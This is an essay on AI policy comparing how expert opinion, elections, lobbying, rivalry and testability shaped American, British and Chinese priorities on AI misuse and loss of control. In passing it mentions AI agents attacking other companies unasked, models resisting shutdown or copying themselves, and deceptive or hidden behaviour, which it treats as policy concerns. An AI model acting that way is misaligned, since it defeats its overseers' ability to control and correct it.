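Political scientists have studied expert influence for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and power, Peter Haas (1992) described "epistemic communities", networks of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Officials who are uncertain turn to these experts, often after a crisis. The experts' influence lasts if they get positions inside government agencies.

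Researchers who fear loss of control fit this description fairly well, but the skeptics do not, because their doubts lead them to different policies. Bender and Gebru questioned whether anyone should build very large models, LeCun wanted companies to release models openly, and Zhu Songchun wanted support for a different kind of AI. If Haas is right, the worried group should have more lasting influence. It did in Britain, where an institute kept employing such people after the government changed. In Washington the group held only a few positions, which gave it little protection when a hostile administration took office.

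Haas also cites the philosopher Jon Elster's view that decision makers can usually list what might happen but cannot say how likely each outcome is. If so, many officials never multiply probability by harm, and a scientist may influence them mainly by getting a danger onto the list or keeping it off. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research focused narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases. Single cases can mislead because scholars are more likely to write about experts who succeeded.

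John Kingdon gave experts a smaller role in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he interviewed people involved in American health and transportation policy. He argued that politicians mostly decide which subjects get attention, while specialists mostly supply the options. In his account, governments act when officials recognize a problem while specialists have a solution ready and the political mood is favorable. A disaster or an election can create this opportunity, but it soon passes.

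The American accord of September 2026 fits Kingdon's theory closely. The break-in at Hugging Face gave officials a problem, California's SB 1047 had included outside audits two years earlier, and congressional elections were five weeks away. Researchers' ideas shaped the content of the companies' promises, but the break-in determined the timing.

#### Experiments on politicians

A few researchers have directly measured how officials respond to information. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes working for a group of lawmakers in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and briefed each of about 75 legislators on four of them, chosen at random. He could then compare support for each bill between the roughly 19 legislators who were briefed on it and the 56 who were not. The briefings changed which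 bills legislators supported.

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Nathan Lee (2021) surveyed state and local policymakers nationwide and showed them research findings. The policymakers shifted their views toward the evidence even when it was awkward for their party.

Only one of these experiments, reported in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), was about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some legislators got a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others got neutral expert information, and a comparison group got only basic facts about the organization that sent the email. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the comparison group, and expert information raised it by about as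 much.

Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for an online seminar, which takes far less commitment than writing a mandate. Still, the result suggests that experts have no special advantage in getting a politician's attention, since a vivid incident can get it just as well.

Officials' own fears also don't automatically become policy. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers before the agent incidents of summer 2026. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most expected something like general AI within a few years. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above their own limit for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. The executive order of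 June 2026 nevertheless dealt only with misuse. The respondents may have had no part in writing it, but its narrow scope was evidently not due to a lack of worried people in national security.

### Three countries side by side

Haas recommended testing experts' influence by comparing countries where they were active with countries where they were not, and policy before and after they became active. The table does this roughly for AI. The second column reports what prominent experts were saying at the time, not how many experts held each view.

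| Country and date | Expert claim | First priority | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2016 | General AI is decades away | Near-term problems, including hacking | The claim |
| US, 2023 | Experts disagree about loss of control | Misuse, with evading control as one of three dangerous abilities | The warnings |
| US, June 2025 | Experts still disagree | Hacking and weapons | The promise to repeal Biden's order, before that year's skeptical essays |
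| US, September 2026 | Agents can attack other companies unasked | Monitoring for both misuse and control | The attack |
| UK, 2023 | Loss of control is a serious possibility, though some disagree | Misuse, with loss of control as one of four test areas | The taskforce, then the warnings, then the institute |
| UK, February 2025 | Risks may come from the models themselves | Misuse, with loss of control kept | The claim |
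| UK, November 2026 | AI may advance faster than people's ability to control it | Human control | The claim |
| China, 2021–2023 | Neural networks are unreliable; language models alone will not reach general AI | Online content | The priority |
| China, November 2025 | Dangerous general AI is not close | Harms from current systems | Unclear |
| China, September 2026 | Machines lack understanding, but some already resist shutdown | Content in binding rules, control in guidance | The content rules |

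The United States in 2016 fits the hypothesis best. Advisers stated a belief about how soon general AI would arrive, and President Obama repeated it and gave it as a reason to worry more about hackers. But that belief was not about whether machines understand. CAICT's November 2025 ranking also depended on a judgment about timing.

The British case partly supports the hypothesis and partly undermines it. Scientists' beliefs seem to have influenced a government mandate there, but those scientists feared loss of control. If Bengio's alarm can influence a minister, another scientist's reassurance presumably can too. The British government also acted without a consensus among researchers. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), British and German participants were skeptical of an intelligence explosion, and people familiar with Chinese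 laboratories reported widespread skepticism there as well. If skepticism among a country's researchers determined its priorities, Britain's and China's priorities should have been more alike.

China in 2026 is the clearest counterexample, because TC260 doubted machine understanding and warned about deceptive models in the same document.

It is just as hard to predict individual scientists' views on risk from their views on understanding. Searle denied that machines understand and dismissed the danger, while Hinton thinks they understand and fears them, as the hypothesis predicts. But Andrew Ng thinks they understand and finds the extinction scenarios implausible. Zeng Yi denies that current AI understands, yet in February 2026 he argued that safety should be the top priority in work on superintelligence, as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) reports. Zhang Bo has a low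 opinion of today's neural networks but also sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience. According to Logogram, he has said that machines cannot become intelligent unless people give them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". An official who knows a scientist's opinion on understanding therefore still has to ask about loss of control, though these examples cannot show which combination of views is most common.

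### Seven other explanations

At least seven other explanations could account for the same priorities. Three countries are too few to separate them statistically, but the dates are evidence against some of them in particular countries.

The Chinese Communist Party's interest in censorship best explains China's content rules, because it is much older than chatbots. But a state can regulate both content and loss of control, so censorship does not explain why China had no binding rules on loss of control. It also explains almost nothing about Britain's priorities. In the United States, it may help explain the order on "woke AI", though that order came weeks after Lutnick had set CAISI's priorities.

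In Washington, the change of government matters more. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, although no scientific discovery that week justified doing so. Britain also changed its governing party, in July 2024, but its new government increased funding for research on control. In China, the same leader stayed in power while official texts became much more specific about the danger. A new government's approach to AI safety seems to depend on whether its party already opposed it.

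Industry lobbying probably explains how weak the rules are, but it does not explain well which risks they cover. SB 1047 covered both misuse and AI acting on its own, and Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the whole bill. In 2026 six companies accepted commitments on both risks once these were voluntary. If lobbyists had steered governments toward misuse, their allies should have objected mainly to rules on control. Fei-Fei Li and Ng objected more to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

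Rivalry between the United States and China was strong throughout these years, so it cannot by itself explain why priorities changed. It does explain some details, such as CAISI's job of looking for hidden behavior in foreign models. It can also push both governments to work on control, because neither wants the other's AI to cause an accident. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

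A country far behind the frontier has less reason to fear what its own models will do. This explanation fits China, where warnings grew more specific as Chinese models caught up, but it fits the United States and Britain badly. American companies led the world in 2025, yet the American government paid less attention to loss of control that year than the British government did, even though Britain's best-known AI developer belongs to Google.

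Agencies also tend to treat a new technology as a new version of their old job. The CAC was responsible for online content before it had to deal with chatbots, and the NSA was an obvious choice to judge how well models can hack. The British institute was new in 2023 and had no old job, but by 2025 its staff were already testing for loss of control, so Peter Kyle would have had to break up a working team to abandon the subject. This explanation is incomplete, though, because governments choose which agency to put in charge. A president who wanted to study loss of control would probably not have started with the NSA.

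#### Misuse is easier to test

Testers can ask a model for working attack code and see whether it produces any. Loss of control is harder to measure because it has not happened yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It adds that researchers can make it more concrete by testing for early signs, such as whether a system can copy itself or resists shutdown.

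Regulators would also need to know how bad a result must be to justify mandatory precautions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can yet say where that threshold should be. Even if experts agreed on one, several abilities might combine in ways that no single test reveals. China's content standard, by contrast, has clear pass marks.

This explanation covers more of the evidence than the other six, because the firm rules in all three countries cover things officials know how to check. The three governments have little else in common. But how hard a risk is to test depends partly on earlier choices. Britain had tests for self-replication because it had told an institute to study loss of control. A government whose scientists dismiss the risk will probably have no such tests, so a deflationary belief could influence its priorities even if officials talk only about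 evidence.

If the real obstacle is a lack of tests rather than scientists' beliefs, rules on control should become firmer once good tests exist, even where leading scientists still deny that machines understand. A month after writing that language models have no true understanding, CAICT decided to add deception and loss of control to its 2026 benchmark, which is a small piece of evidence for the testing explanation.

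### Choosing advisers who already agree

The influence may also run from governments to scientists. Haas accepted that leaders sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they already want, and that they can blame the experts if it fails. Britain's Science Research Council steered Lighthill's supposedly independent survey in this way. Ian Hogarth had already published his warning when the British government chose him to lead its taskforce, so he may have gotten the job because ministers shared some of his concern. Trump's advisers on AI came from investment firms that disliked regulation. In each case a belief came before a policy, as the hypothesis requires, but the government had chosen the person who held that belief.

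Haas added that such advisers can still lead policy in a direction the politicians did not expect. Governor Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li after vetoing a bill she had opposed. Even if he hoped her group would end the debate, its report became a source for SB 53.

Employers can also shape what scientists say. Hinton gave his warning after leaving Google. LeCun's views suited Meta's interests, but he kept them when he left to run his own company, which also has an interest in calling language models a dead end. Surveys show little sign of a large effect. Karanam found that about the same share of industry and university researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to say that others overstated catastrophic risks, but the industry group was very small.

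In China the pressure comes from the party. Logogram notes that prominent experts generally avoid contradicting its guidelines and sometimes repeat messages from officials. But they have considerable freedom until the leaders settle a question. Huang Tiejun used that freedom in 2023 to sign an international letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, although he did not expect general AI until about 2045. He also co-wrote his paper on its dangers five years before Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control". Those early statements are better evidence of what a Chinese scientist believes than the same warning would be in late 2026, when it had become the official line.
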